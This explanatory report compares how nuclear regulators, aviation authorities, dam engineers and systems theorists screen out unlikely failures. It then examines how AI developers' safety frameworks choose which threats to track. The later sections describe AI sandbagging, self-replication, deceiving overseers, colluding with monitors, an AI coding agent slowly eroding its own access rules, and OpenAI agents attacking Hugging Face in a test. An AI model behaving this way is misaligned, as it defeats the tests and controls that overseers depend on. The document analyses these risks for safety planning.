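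The units also differ. If an airliner flies 3,000 hours a year and a particular catastrophic failure just meets the target, the chance of that failure is 3 in a million a year, which is higher than the fuel-cycle limit for external events. The Yucca Mountain figure is less strict than it looks, because a repository has to contain its waste for much longer than any factory operates. Over 10,000 years, one chance in 100 million a year adds up to 1 in 10,000.

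One argument for a frequency limit is that reviewers have limited time, which is better spent on more likely failures, such as a sticking valve. An asteroid could physically hit any building, so a test of physical possibility alone would never remove asteroids from the list. Planning for an impact would achieve little, since one large enough to destroy a plant could also devastate the surrounding region.

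The other argument is that a stated limit lets outsiders check the decision. The NRC wants objective criteria so that different analysts get the same result, partly because the people who assess a later change to a plant may not have worked on the original analysis. NEI has a similar aim. A reviewer can ask for the data behind a frequency and repeat the calculation, or check a physical argument, for example by measuring how much water the tailings hold. The workshops insisted on a definition of "negligible" because outsiders can't check a bare statement that a failure is negligible.

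A single frequency limit has the drawback of treating small and large accidents alike. NEI deals with this by comparing each sequence's frequency with the radiation dose that a person at the site boundary would receive. The reference dose is 25 rem (0.25 sieverts) at 1 in 10,000 plant-years and 750 rem (7.5 sieverts), which would kill most people who went untreated, at 5 in 10 million. Between these two points on NEI's curve, the dose rises by a factor of 30 while the frequency falls by a factor of 200, so the worst accidents have to be disproportionately rarer. NEI uses the curve to guide attention to particular sequences, not to pass or fail them.

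### The evidence behind a small number

The usefulness of a frequency limit depends on how well analysts estimate the frequencies they compare with it. The NRC describes a simple way to make these estimates in *Use of Appendix A Risk Index Methodology*. The analyst expresses the frequency or probability of each step in an accident as a power of ten and uses the exponent as its score. An initiating event that happens once in ten years scores −1, and a safeguard that fails 1 time in 100 scores −2. The total is −3, or about one accident in 1,000 years. An accident with high consequences needs a total of −5 or lower.

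Analysts can easily reach −5 on paper by giving one safeguard a very low score. The NRC warns that evidence can rarely justify a score of −4 or −5 for a single safeguard, because these scores mean a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. NRC guidance also treats the limits as approximate orders of magnitude, so it would be a mistake to reject an accident at 1.1 in 100,000 and accept another at 0.9 in 100,000 without looking at how the analysts reached those figures.

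People also confuse the chance that something fails when needed with the number of times it fails in a year. The NRC gives the example of a worker who has to sample a uranium solution before it goes into a tank whose shape could permit a chain reaction. If the worker gets this wrong 1 time in 100 and the plant makes 100 transfers a year, the error will happen about once a year. An analyst who enters 1 in 100 as the yearly frequency understates it by a factor of 100, which is enough to move an accident across a limit.

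For rare events, the analyst also has to decide which estimate to compare with the limit. NEI's table of definitions applies the limit of 5 in 10 million to the average estimate, but its description of the procedure uses the 95th percentile, a high estimate that the analyst thinks has only a 5 per cent chance of being too low. A sequence with an average of 2 in 10 million and a 95th percentile of 8 in 10 million would be below the limit according to the table but above it according to the procedure. The high estimate is safer for screening because a poorly understood event then stays in until somebody has evidence that it is rare.

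### How many rare failures add up

Even with perfect estimates, the result depends on how finely the analyst divides the failures. Suppose a team finds that water could erode a channel through an embankment dam with a frequency of 4 in a million per year. This is above a limit of 1 in a million, so the team keeps the failure mode. A more careful team describes eight separate paths through the same embankment, each with a frequency of 0.5 in a million per year. Every path falls below the limit, so this team drops all eight, although the dam is no safer.

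On a larger scale, a risk assessment might contain 200 sequences, each with a frequency of 5 in 10 million a year. Every one would pass a limit of 1 in a million. Together, however, they give

200 × 0.0000005 = 0.0001 a year

or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times the limit. (Adding frequencies this way is accurate enough when the sequences are rare and do not overlap.) If the team screens the sequences one at a time, it reports no risk from any of them.

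The number of sequences in this example is realistic, since the NRC notes that the analysis of one fuel-cycle plant may identify hundreds. Dam reviewers face the same difficulty, because FERC's rule of describing each failure path separately produces many small frequencies instead of the few larger ones a rougher description would give. Under a numerical limit, a team can then drop more by describing failures in more detail.

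Analysts can avoid much of this by grouping sequences before they screen them. NEI has them group similar sequences into families, using criteria much like those for grouping initiating events. They then add up the frequencies within each family and assign the total to a class. If the 200 sequences form ten families of 20, each family has a frequency of 1 in 100,000 and stays in the analysis, whereas screening first would have removed all 200 sequences.

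NEI also counts frequencies for a whole plant, which may contain several small reactors. If an accident has a frequency of 1 in 10 million a year at each of ten reactors, its frequency for the plant is 1 in a million a year, which is above the lowest limit. If the developer could count each reactor separately, the accident would be below that limit.

Grouping does not help if the failures have little in common. Two hundred unrelated sequences would form 200 families, and all of them could still pass. This calls for a limit on the total. NEI sets three, which apply to all the licensing events together:

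- Events that give a dose above 100 millirem (1 millisievert) at the site boundary should happen no more than once per plant-year in total.
- The average risk of an early death from radiation, for a person within a mile (1.6 kilometres) of the site boundary, must not exceed 5 in 10 million per plant-year.
- The average risk of a later death from cancer, for a person within 10 miles (16 kilometres), must not exceed 2 in a million per plant-year.

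NEI's three totals still leave out the rarest sequences, because they cover only the licensing events, which stop at 5 in 10 million a year. Both the individual limit and the totals could therefore miss a large number of families just below that figure. The guidance keeps the rare sequences in the results, so an analyst can add up everything below the cutoff. Any team with a frequency limit could do the same and report the sum. In the example of the 200 sequences, the sum would show that screening had removed a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year.

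Regulators can also set a limit for each accident by dividing up an acceptable total. The NRC aims to have no accidental nuclear chain reactions at fuel-cycle plants, which it interprets as fewer than one every 100 years across the whole industry. From this it derives its limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for each serious accident. About a thousand possible accidents at that limit would add up to one every 100 years on average. A few plants with hundreds of possible accidents each could reach a thousand, so the NRC expects most accidents to be substantially rarer than the limit wherever feasible.

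The aviation target has a similar origin. European guidance starts from the historical rate of serious accidents, about one per million flight hours, and attributes a tenth of them to failures of the aircraft's systems, or one per 10 million flight hours. It then assumes that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, a number it describes as arbitrary, and divides by 100 to set a target of one per billion flight hours for each. An aircraft with 1,000 possible catastrophic failures could meet the target for each one and still have ten times the intended overall rate of catastrophic system failures.

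### Why reactors also have to withstand a fixed set of accidents

As well as considering frequencies, nuclear regulators require a plant to withstand a set of design basis accidents without losing the equipment that protects the public. The applicant analyses each accident using deliberately pessimistic assumptions. For the water-cooled reactors that make up the US fleet, applicants traditionally chose candidate accidents from a list of past cases and judged subjectively how often each would happen. The list normally included a break in the largest coolant pipe.

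A fixed set protects against overconfidence about frequencies. If a designer must show that the plant survives a broken pipe, it matters much less whether the pipe breaks once in 10,000 years or once in a million. Supporters of the physical test make the same argument about tailings. But a fixed set can also draw attention away from failures outside it, as the largest pipe break did before Three Mile Island. A list for water-cooled reactors is also of limited use for a reactor cooled by molten salt or helium, because its equipment can fail in different ways.

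Probabilistic risk assessment makes up for some of these weaknesses. It covers many combinations of failures, including sequences that begin with a minor fault, and NEI considers it the only tool that can systematically find the events specific to a new design. But its results depend on uncertain data and on a list of initiating events that may be incomplete. NEI therefore combines it with fixed rules to cover the uncertainties it does not address. This follows the NRC's 1995 policy that probabilistic methods should complement the older approach.

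Under NEI's guidance, the two methods start from the same material. Designers first propose a list of events from experience and engineering judgement. They then build a probabilistic assessment, use it to revise the list, and repeat this as the design develops. For each design basis event, they define a matching design basis accident, in which only the equipment with the highest safety classification works.

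Suppose a reactor loses its normal cooling once in 1,000 plant-years, and two backup systems can take over. One has the highest safety classification, while the other is ordinary industrial equipment. In the probabilistic assessment, the analyst gives each system a probability of failure. In the design basis accident, the analyst assumes that the ordinary system does not work, so the other has to keep the dose at the site boundary within the regulatory limit of 25 rem by itself, even at the 95th percentile of the dose estimate. If the analyst has been too optimistic about the ordinary system, the probabilistic result will be wrong, but the plant will still have one system that can handle the accident alone.

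Frequency still influences which accidents get this treatment, because the lower limit for design basis events is 1 in 10,000 plant-years. NEI allows for uncertainty in the estimates near this limit. If a sequence has an average frequency of 8 in 100,000 but a 95th percentile of 2 in 10,000, analysts evaluate it as both a design basis event and a beyond design basis event. NRC staff note in a draft guide, *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, that the set of accidents also depends on the rules under which a developer applies for a licence. Two developers with similar reactors may therefore have to analyse somewhat different sets.

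## The case against sorting failures into credible and non-credible

Small and colleagues report two tests, physical possibility and negligible frequency. Under either test, a team plans for some failures and drops the rest. Some critics object to the sorting itself. Consultants who work on tailings dams argue that it distracts teams and removes scenarios before anyone has assessed them. Systems theorists argue that an accident can develop without a broken part or a distinct initiating event, so a review that looks for these may miss it.

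### Dropping scenarios before assessing them

Some tailings consultants would drop the labels "credible" and "non-credible". They want teams to identify potential failure modes thoroughly, but think arguing over which ones are credible distracts from making the facility safer. Operators have a financial reason to argue that a failure mode is not credible, since each credible one adds to the breach analysis, and they have room to argue while companies use their own definitions. A team could spend an hour debating whether a slide is credible when everyone already agrees that the owner should clear the blocked drain that might cause it.

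A review can start with potential risks instead of credible failure modes. In a response to the consultation on the global standard, Brehaut (2020) quotes a Mining Association of Canada guide that describes both approaches. The first estimates how likely the various consequences of the risks are, and the second considers the conditions connected with the credible failure modes.

Franco and Cesar Oboni, risk consultants at SRK, object more strongly. An SRK Consulting article promoting their method calls it "censorship" to consider only credible scenarios. If a team drops a scenario while still identifying risks, nobody estimates its probability or consequences, so nobody finds out whether the team was right to drop it. The article recommends keeping every scenario until the assessment is complete, then using the results to remove the far-fetched ones.

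The article also questions whether experts have enough experience to declare a failure impossible. It credits an expert with 10,000 hours of practice, little more than the 8,760 hours that one dam operates in a year. The world's roughly 3,500 tailings dams together operate for about 30 million hours a year. Consulting ten experts from the same generation adds little, because they all worked through the same period.

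This comparison is weaker than it seems, because engineers also learn from records of failures they never saw, and they can calculate. If a team measures the water in the tailings and finds too little for them to flow, it can rule out a mudflow without long experience. The argument is stronger against an expert who rules out a failure only because they have never heard of one like it.

The charge of censorship applies more strongly to the Bureau of Reclamation's early screening than to a review that describes every candidate failure mode in full before rejecting any.

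### Small deficiencies that combine

The Obonis also argue that a failure mode explains how a dam can fail but not why. SRK Consulting cites the Oroville spillway and the Fundão tailings dam in Brazil, which collapsed in 2015, as failures with complex sets of causes. Investigators often find several minor problems that happened to coincide.

An invented example shows how sorting could hide such a combination. A tailings dam has three safeguards against overtopping, which are a ditch that leads storm water around the pond, a spillway, and spare room in the pond. The team considers overtopping caused by a blocked ditch, a blocked spillway, or an overfull pond. It rejects each because the other two safeguards would cope, which assumes that they are working. If each safeguard is unavailable a tenth of the time, independently of the others, all three would be unavailable during 1 storm in 1,000.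 But if the mine has stopped paying for maintenance, they may all be unavailable together, and the figure could be as high as 1 in 10.

This is a common-cause failure, a kind that Oboni and Oboni (2025) consider central in *Optimizing Tailings Dam Safety*. They trace the vast majority of dam failures to human choices in investigation, design, construction and management, which can weaken many parts of a dam at once. Their method, ORE2_Tailings, uses more than 30 indicators of a dam's condition instead of a list of failure modes. Software converts the indicators into numbers, combines them into a yearly probability of failure, and estimates how much each group of causes contributes.

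They demonstrate the method on three dams that have the same climate and the same design criteria for stability but differ in how carefully they were investigated, designed, built and managed. For extreme rain, the model gives a yearly probability of failure of about 1 in 2,700 for the best dam, 1 in 440 for the middle one and 1 in 100 for the worst. A bare list of failure modes might look much the same for all three. However, the model's developers decided how strongly poor care raises the probability, so the example illustrates their claim but does not test it.

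The accident records are a weak basis for any classification by cause. The Obonis compare two sets of data on past failures, which they had to rearrange to fit their categories. Poor construction accounts for 24 per cent of the 70 failures in one set and 52 per cent of the 92 in the other, and they blame the difference on the quality of the records. As they say, this undermines lists of failure modes, but it also undermines a model calibrated on past failures.

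The Obonis also have a product to promote, ORE2_Tailings. SRK Consulting's *Tailings Risk Assessment Methods Comparison* presents it as better than failure mode and effects analysis and several other methods. The main evidence is that the model, applied to a large sample of dams, implies slightly fewer than three catastrophic failures a year worldwide, while the historical average is slightly more than three. The developers adjusted the model to match history, so agreement on the total is not surprising, and it does not show that the model identifies the dams most likely to fail. Outsiders cannot review the code, though SRK replies that this is also true of the software many engineers use to simulate dam breaches.

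The Obonis set a limit too. They adopt a "credibility threshold" of around 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, and say that people should foresee and plan for anything more likely. Their best dam has a 4.7 in a million chance per year of failing in dry weather. If the threshold is a yearly figure, this failure is credible at the 1 in a million end of their range but not at the 1 in 100,000 end. They would therefore face the same dispute over where to draw the line, but later, when they had an estimate to discuss.

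Planners also need someone to choose which floods to map. *Assessing Credible Modes of Failure* (2015), from the engineering consultancy Knight Piésold, defends the sorting by arguing that flood maps for dam failures that are not credible offer little insight into the actual risks. The predicted flood depends heavily on how much water the analysts assume at the start and where they assume the dam breaks, so a team that has ruled out no failures still has to make that choice.

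### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The systems-theory objection comes mainly from Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including its operators, software and management. In her account, accidents happen when the people and machines in control do not keep the system within safe limits, which can occur even when every part works as designed.

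Suppose a train's door controller opens the doors whenever a passenger raises the alarm. A passenger sees smoke and raises the alarm while the train is moving fast. The alarm works, the software applies its rule, and the motors open the doors. An engineer who inspected each part for faults would find none, because the mistake is in the rule, which ignores the train's speed.

Some systems theorists also doubt that every accident has an identifiable start. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) argue that analysts who use event trees and fault trees assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control over AI may lack. They studied a generic AI company that uses an AI agent to write code for its own systems, and reconstructed its safeguards from public sources. These sources describe the controls that enforce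 access rules, but not who writes or updates the rules. Reviewers examine each code change, but the published arrangements include no check on the changes' combined effect. The safeguards could slowly become too weak for the agent even if each change looked reasonable. Carlucci and colleagues stress that this is a gap in the public record, and that companies may have people in charge of the rules without saying so.

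These are two separate criticisms. The train door example is an objection to failure mode and effects analysis, but not to the chains of events that dam engineers use, which need not include a broken part. FERC's Dam A, for example, could have overtopped because nobody had planned how to blast open its emergency spillway. Only the claim about gradual change is an objection to requiring a credible initiating event.

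Even accounts of gradual failure usually include events. *Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay by a former risk modeller at the UK's AI Security Institute, applies Leveson's ideas to AI and takes its title from her book. The essay describes loss of control as an unfolding process, often a breach at one level of oversight followed by escalation. Its examples include an ill-advised decision to deploy a system and a court ruling with large consequences. An analyst could list both as initiating events, although neither would look like the start of an accident at the time.

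### System-Theoretic Process Analysis, step by step

Leveson's method for finding such accidents is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which she has developed since 2004. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies it to systems that contain AI. In its worked example, an imaginary intelligence agency has legal access to suspects' chat messages, and an AI agent reads them and alerts human officers when it detects a planned bombing.

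The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, here a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA, a "hazard" is a dangerous state of the system, not a source of harm, so the hazard in this example is a bomb threat that nobody has identified.

Next, the analysts draw the control structure, which shows how each controller instructs a controlled process and gets feedback on whether it is working. In the example, the controllers are the human overseers, and the controlled process is the monitoring system, including the agent and the officers who receive its alerts. The overseers can update the agent, change the terms it looks for or add extra screening. They get feedback by checking samples of the conversations and comparing the agent's alerts with information on threats from other sources.

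The third step is to look for unsafe control actions, which are things a controller does or fails to do that could lead to a hazard. Analysts ask four questions about each control action, and Barrett and colleagues give one answer to each:

- Could the overseers fail to act when they should? They might leave an inadequate agent in service.
- Could they act when they should not? An unnecessary update might cause new errors.
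- Could they act at the wrong time? They might withdraw or modify the agent too late.
- Could the action last too long or end too soon? They might withdraw the agent, wrongly decide that it is safe and put it back into service.

The last step is to work out why a controller would do any of these things. These explanations are called loss scenarios. Many involve the controller's process model, meaning its beliefs about how the system works and what state the system is in. The operators at Three Mile Island acted on a mistaken process model when they cut back the emergency pumps. In the agency example, the overseers might leave the agent alone because they have miscalculated its error rate. Analysts also consider cases where instructions arrive late or the system does not respond to them as intended.

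Barrett and colleagues find 13 loss scenarios for the agency. Five concern the overseers, six concern the agent's own behaviour, one concerns the way instructions reach the agent, and one concerns the feedback. They also describe 16 general scenarios, meant as prompts for people who analyse other AI systems, and a table of causes with about 23 entries. They call the table preliminary and do not claim it is complete.

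### What a list of initiating events would miss

Barrett and colleagues describe their scenarios in enough detail for a rough comparison with a list of initiating events, though they did not make this comparison themselves. Only some of the scenarios begin with something that happens at a particular time.

| Loss scenario for the agency | Possible initiating event |
|---|---|
| An update changes what the agent flags in an unexpected way | The update |
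| New search terms take effect too late | The suspects start using new coded language |
| Overseers miscalculate the agent's error rate | The faulty calculation |
| Overseers depend on the agent and do not correct its repeated mistakes | None |
| The overseers' understanding of the agent gradually becomes outdated | None |

Several of the 16 general scenarios also lack a clear beginning. Safety rules can become inadequate as AI systems grow more capable. An organisation can come to depend so heavily on a system that its managers are unwilling to switch it off. After a period without accidents, people may gradually stop following precautions because they take good luck as proof that the precautions were unnecessary.

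A list of initiating events could still capture the accident itself. Following Leveson, Barrett and colleagues say that weaknesses build up until some triggering event exposes them. In the agency example, that event would be a real bomb plot. An analyst could put "suspects discuss a planned bombing" at the start of an event tree and ask whether the agent flags it and, if not, whether the overseers notice.

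The analyst may put the wrong probability on the overseers' branch. As an invented example, suppose that in the first month the overseers would miss 1 in 10 of the plots that the agent overlooks, but after two years of relying on the agent they would miss 1 in 2. An analyst who kept the first figure would understate the risk on this path by a factor of five. The event tree can include the correct figure, but nothing in its structure prompts the analyst to ask whether the overseers are still paying attention. STPA prompts this through its questions about the controller's beliefs and feedback.

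The remedies can differ too. According to Barrett and colleagues, Leveson considers it a mistake to respond to an accident by addressing only the event that triggered it, because the weaknesses the accident exposed would remain. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits of the controls and a formal check that each change to the system does not introduce new weaknesses.

### Comparisons with part-by-part analysis

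In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) randomly assigned 21 students at the University of Stuttgart to three groups of seven. They had the students apply STPA, fault tree analysis, and failure mode and effects analysis to the software that controls train doors, anti-lock brakes, and aircraft collision warnings. They then counted how many different software safety requirements the students identified with each method.

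The students identified more requirements with STPA than with the other two methods, but they took longer. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner found no significant difference in how easy the students considered the methods to use or understand. The experiment is useful because it measured results as well as opinions. However, the students had little experience, and the additional requirements were not necessarily important. The systems were also ordinary control software, far simpler than an AI agent that reads conversations.

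In a study summarised by Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, Leveson and colleagues applied STPA to an aircraft's wheel brakes and compared the results with those of the aviation industry's recommended process, which includes fault trees and failure mode and effects analysis. They reported that STPA revealed hazards which that process had omitted, especially hazards involving software, human behaviour and operations. The study covered a single case, and one of the people who judged it had invented STPA.

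STPA can also miss many hazards when the control structure isn't detailed enough. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares the standard method with DeepSTPA, a more detailed version for systems that use machine learning. DeepSTPA also covers the development process and the individual functions of the learned component. It revealed hazards that the standard version had missed, but the analysis was more complicated and took longer.

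### Selection at another step

Longer lists make selection harder to avoid. For a system with 50 control actions, analysts have 200 questions to answer in the third step of STPA. If half the answers are unsafe control actions, and each has five possible explanations, the team has 500 loss scenarios. None of the method's four steps ranks them by likelihood, so the team needs another way to decide which ones deserve a safeguard, a test or an emergency plan.

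Published analyses of AI systems already select which losses, hazards or unsafe control actions to examine in detail. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) lists unsafe control actions but explores loss scenarios for only some of them. Carlucci and colleagues define six losses and concentrate on two, then identify eight hazards and work through one as an illustration. These analyses are demonstrations, so they did not need complete coverage. But a company analysing a real system would also have to select, because it would run out of time at some point.

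Analysts also rule out failures when they draw the control structure, before they have any scenarios to discuss. Barrett and colleagues chose a single control loop with human controllers and studied only the period when the system is in operation. They left out AI systems that modify their own training, interactions among several AI agents, and people who deliberately undermine the controls. Each exclusion removes a whole family of scenarios, whereas a team assessing a dam usually strikes out failure modes one by one.

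Barrett and colleagues state their exclusions, so selection at this stage need not be hidden. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts would probably draw different control structures and find different hazards, but argue that the method at least lets others examine those judgements. Teams that review dams also disagree. But an outsider reading a finished STPA may struggle to tell whether a scenario is missing because the analysts rejected it, placed it outside the boundary or never thought of it. FERC's table of outcomes at least separates rejected scenarios from those missing for the other two reasons.

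The two approaches can work together. Mylius suggests using STPA to complement the techniques that AI companies already have, or to check what they have missed. A team could take its loss scenarios from STPA and give each one an outcome and written reasons, as FERC requires. For scenarios with no initiating event, the team could instead record a condition to watch. At the intelligence agency, this might be the share of the agent's known mistakes that the overseers correct, with a set level at which somebody has to step in.

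## How AI developers and laws decide which threats count as plausible

AI developers decide which threats, such as help with biological weapons, to test for in every new model and which to leave to other policies. Many large developers publish these choices in a safety framework, a company policy on catastrophic risks from its most capable models (called frontier models). If a developer leaves out a threat, it may release one model after another without testing for it.

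### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria, all of which a risk must meet before OpenAI treats the capability behind it as a "Tracked Category". OpenAI measures these capabilities whenever it releases a frontier model and prepares safeguards for them in advance.

OpenAI requires a threat to be plausible, which means that someone can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI would enable a severe harm. It attaches no probability to this, so the criterion resembles the physical test that some tailings engineers use. By itself, the criterion excludes little, because an imaginative team can find a pathway to almost any harm.

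The risk must also be measurable, meaning that OpenAI can build or adopt capability tests that closely track the potential for harm. Dam engineers have no equivalent rule. If they cannot measure the water in a tailings facility, they have a reason to drill more holes, and they keep the mudflow on their list of failure modes in the meantime. OpenAI's criterion suits a policy built on test results, but it can exclude even a very dangerous threat because the science of testing is immature.

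The third criterion, severity, requires a "plausible threat model" in which thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Like ICMM's formula for credible failure modes, this criterion is circular, because it uses the word "plausible" to define which threats are plausible.

The outcome must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about at the same scale, at the same cost or with the same kind of attacker using the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI. This limits the list to harms that AI makes possible or much easier. Because the baseline excludes all frontier AI, a threat stays on the list even if a competitor releases a model that can do the same damage.

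Finally, the harm must be instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel it at once or that it becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible way to remedy it. A released virus qualifies, but a slow decline in how closely people watch for an AI system's mistakes might not, even if it eventually contributed to a disaster.

The payment agent described earlier shows how this selection differs from a dam review. The fraud has a mechanism, an initiating event and a complete progression, and a security team could easily test for it. But it fails the severity criterion because the company loses only 8,000 dollars, and it probably fails the novelty criterion because criminals forged invoices long before 2021. OpenAI says its other safety work covers harms below the severity threshold, so it can exclude a threat from this framework without considering it impossible.

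### Threats that do not meet the criteria

Three capabilities are on the tracked list: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI keeps a second list of "Research Categories" for threats that may cause severe harm but do not meet the criteria. They are:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction
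- autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability to survive, copy itself and acquire resources
- sandbagging, which means performing differently in safety tests than in real use
- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving overseers or colluding with the models that monitor it
- nuclear and radiological weapons.

This list works somewhat like FERC's "insufficient information" outcome, since OpenAI promises to develop the threat models and tests further. But two of the listed threats, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, are of a different kind. They may harm nobody directly, yet they could disable the tests and controls that OpenAI relies on for everything else, much as losing the cooling water supply can disable a nuclear plant's emergency equipment. If a model sandbags, OpenAI's rules require the company to overcome this in testing or assume a conservative upper bound on the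 model's ability. If a model with a high tracked capability can undermine safeguards, the argument for its safety has to hold despite that.

OpenAI gives two reasons for putting nuclear weapons on its research list: a builder would need classified expertise, fissile material and specialised equipment, and nobody can fully study the threat outside a classified setting. The first reason is a judgement about progression, since the attacker would get stuck partway. The second is about measurement, and limits what OpenAI can know about the threat without making it any less dangerous.

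The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dropped persuasion. OpenAI wrote that many of the challenges need solutions at the level of society and that persuasion does not fit its criteria. It referred to its definition of severe harm but did not go through the criteria one by one, so it is unclear whether persuasion also failed on measurement or speed. FERC would want fuller reasons for rejecting a failure mode. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument unconvincing. He wrote that developers still have a responsibility to address a threat that may also need a response from society, and he noted that the first version had a threshold for a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were split over the new version as a whole, with some praising its clearer categories and its attention to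 emerging threats.

### The revision that OpenAI announced in 2026

In August 2026, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation of research systems, wider monitoring and more evidence of good behaviour during training, which OpenAI promises to add to the framework, but it contains no new criteria for choosing threats. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI used the existing framework to classify a new model, Astra, as the first to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November 2026 do not include a revised framework. The five criteria of April 2025 therefore still appear to be in force.

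The August changes go beyond the tracked list in one respect. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and the largest training runs because it considered these the riskiest. It now also monitors activities it had screened out as less dangerous, namely smaller training runs and evaluations in which capable models use tools.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggested an approach that would depend less on naming threats. Developers would agree on shared thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, and would need to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Perplexity measures the size of the hazard, so a model could cross a threshold before anyone had described a way for it to cause harm. The tailings standard's rule for brittle material does not depend on a named trigger either. However,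 a general measure gives little help in deciding which safeguard to build.

### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of July 2026, starts from four situations that call for stronger protection:

- A model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons that are already known.
- A model could replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind.
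- People rely heavily on AI systems with access to sensitive assets, and it is plausible that these systems could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- AI systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields where fast progress might threaten international security.

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, giving existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples but no number of deaths. Some of its thresholds are quite specific, though. The threshold for new weapons assumes a team with millions of dollars and members with recent doctorates from leading programmes. Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world. The weapon could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more. This threshold describes an attacker, an obstacle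 and how a model would remove it, which is a large part of a failure mode.

The threshold for sabotage is less demanding about the initiating event, because it assumes one. Anthropic asks whether the systems could do the damage "if directed toward this goal", deliberately or inadvertently. This is cautious because a developer cannot avoid the threshold by arguing that its model would never try to cause harm. That argument comes later, when the developer has to make the case that sabotage will not happen. Anthropic accepts that this case may be fairly simple while the risk is "merely plausible", and may then rest on what the model cannot do.

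"Plausible" sets a low bar for starting an analysis. At Anthropic, a threat that meets it leads to a written argument about the risk. ICMM uses "credible" in a similar way, but a failure mode that meets its test leads to an emergency plan.

Ease of measurement also influences Anthropic's selection. The fourth threshold covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now the company tests only AI research. It gives three reasons: AI systems are probably strongest in that field, it is easier to assess than the others, and faster AI research could quickly bring on all the other threats.

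Anthropic publishes its more detailed threat models in separate Risk Reports. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August contains a threat model for misaligned systems (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) and a list of specific pathways, with a risk assessment for each. One of the report's eight main claims is that "threat modeling is sufficient". Dam and nuclear reviewers also have to defend claims about completeness, and it is useful that Anthropic makes its claim openly. If the claim is wrong, low estimates for the listed pathways don't measure the risk from the missing one.

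### Google DeepMind and Meta

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* works backwards from severe harm. The company identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause such harm, then asks what minimum capability a model would need to follow each path, which it calls a critical capability level. Nuclear analysts similarly work back from core damage to its causes. The 2025 version added harmful manipulation to its list, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. The two companies had access to much the same research, so the difference comes mostly from their selection rules.

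Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, begins with catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons. Its criteria resemble OpenAI's, and OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework helped shape its own. An outcome counts as plausible only if Meta can identify a causal pathway to it and define at least one threat scenario along that pathway that the company could simulate. This requirement takes the place of a separate criterion for measurement. One of Meta's scenarios is a fully automated break-in at a large company whose network follows good security practice.

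The four developers describe the three parts of a failure mode unevenly.

| Developer | Mechanism | Initiating event | Progression |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The capability that would enable the harm | An actor: a malicious user or a misaligned model | A causal pathway for each category; later, each way the harm could happen in a particular release |
| Anthropic | The capability and, for some threats, the obstacle it removes | An actor, or a system "directed" towards sabotage | Threat models, with specific pathways in the Risk Report |
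| Google DeepMind | The minimum capability that a path requires | An actor, or the model itself | The main foreseeable paths to severe harm |
| Meta | The capability that a scenario requires | An actor with a goal | A causal pathway with at least one scenario |

All four specify who or what might cause the harm, but their selection rules do not require identifying the event that would start the sequence, such as a theft of the model or a change in its permissions. For deliberate misuse, this leaves out how often attackers try, which affects the risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If ten groups try each year, the expected number of successful attacks per year rises from 0.01 to 0.1. If one group tries every ten years, it rises from 0.0001 to 0.001. The risk differs by a factor of 100 between the two cases, although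 the model's capability is the same. Some researchers have begun to estimate such figures.

OpenAI comes closest to describing a full failure mode at a later stage, when a model reaches its "High" threshold. Staff then identify the plausible ways the harm could occur in the planned release, match safeguards to each one, choose how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness, and set the level it must reach. The resulting Safeguards Report must also state the remaining risk. A dam engineer would recognise most of this process, but OpenAI applies it only to categories it has already selected and models that have already crossed a threshold.

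### The evidence that makes a threat plausible

Expert argument can be enough for a developer to add a threat to its list of plausible ones. OpenAI draws on its own research, academics, independent specialists, industry bodies and the US government, and its internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models. The company says that past experience is an important source of information, but that new threats may need strong safeguards before they have caused harm. For example, a developer has good reason to list biological weapons before AI has helped anyone cause a pandemic.

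Laboratory tests can show that a model is able to find security flaws or correct mistakes in a laboratory procedure, but they do not establish that a criminal group would use the model, obtain the other materials and avoid the police. Meta's demand for a scenario that it can simulate narrows the gap between testing a model's abilities and assessing a real attack, but a simulation still leaves out whatever its designers did not think of.

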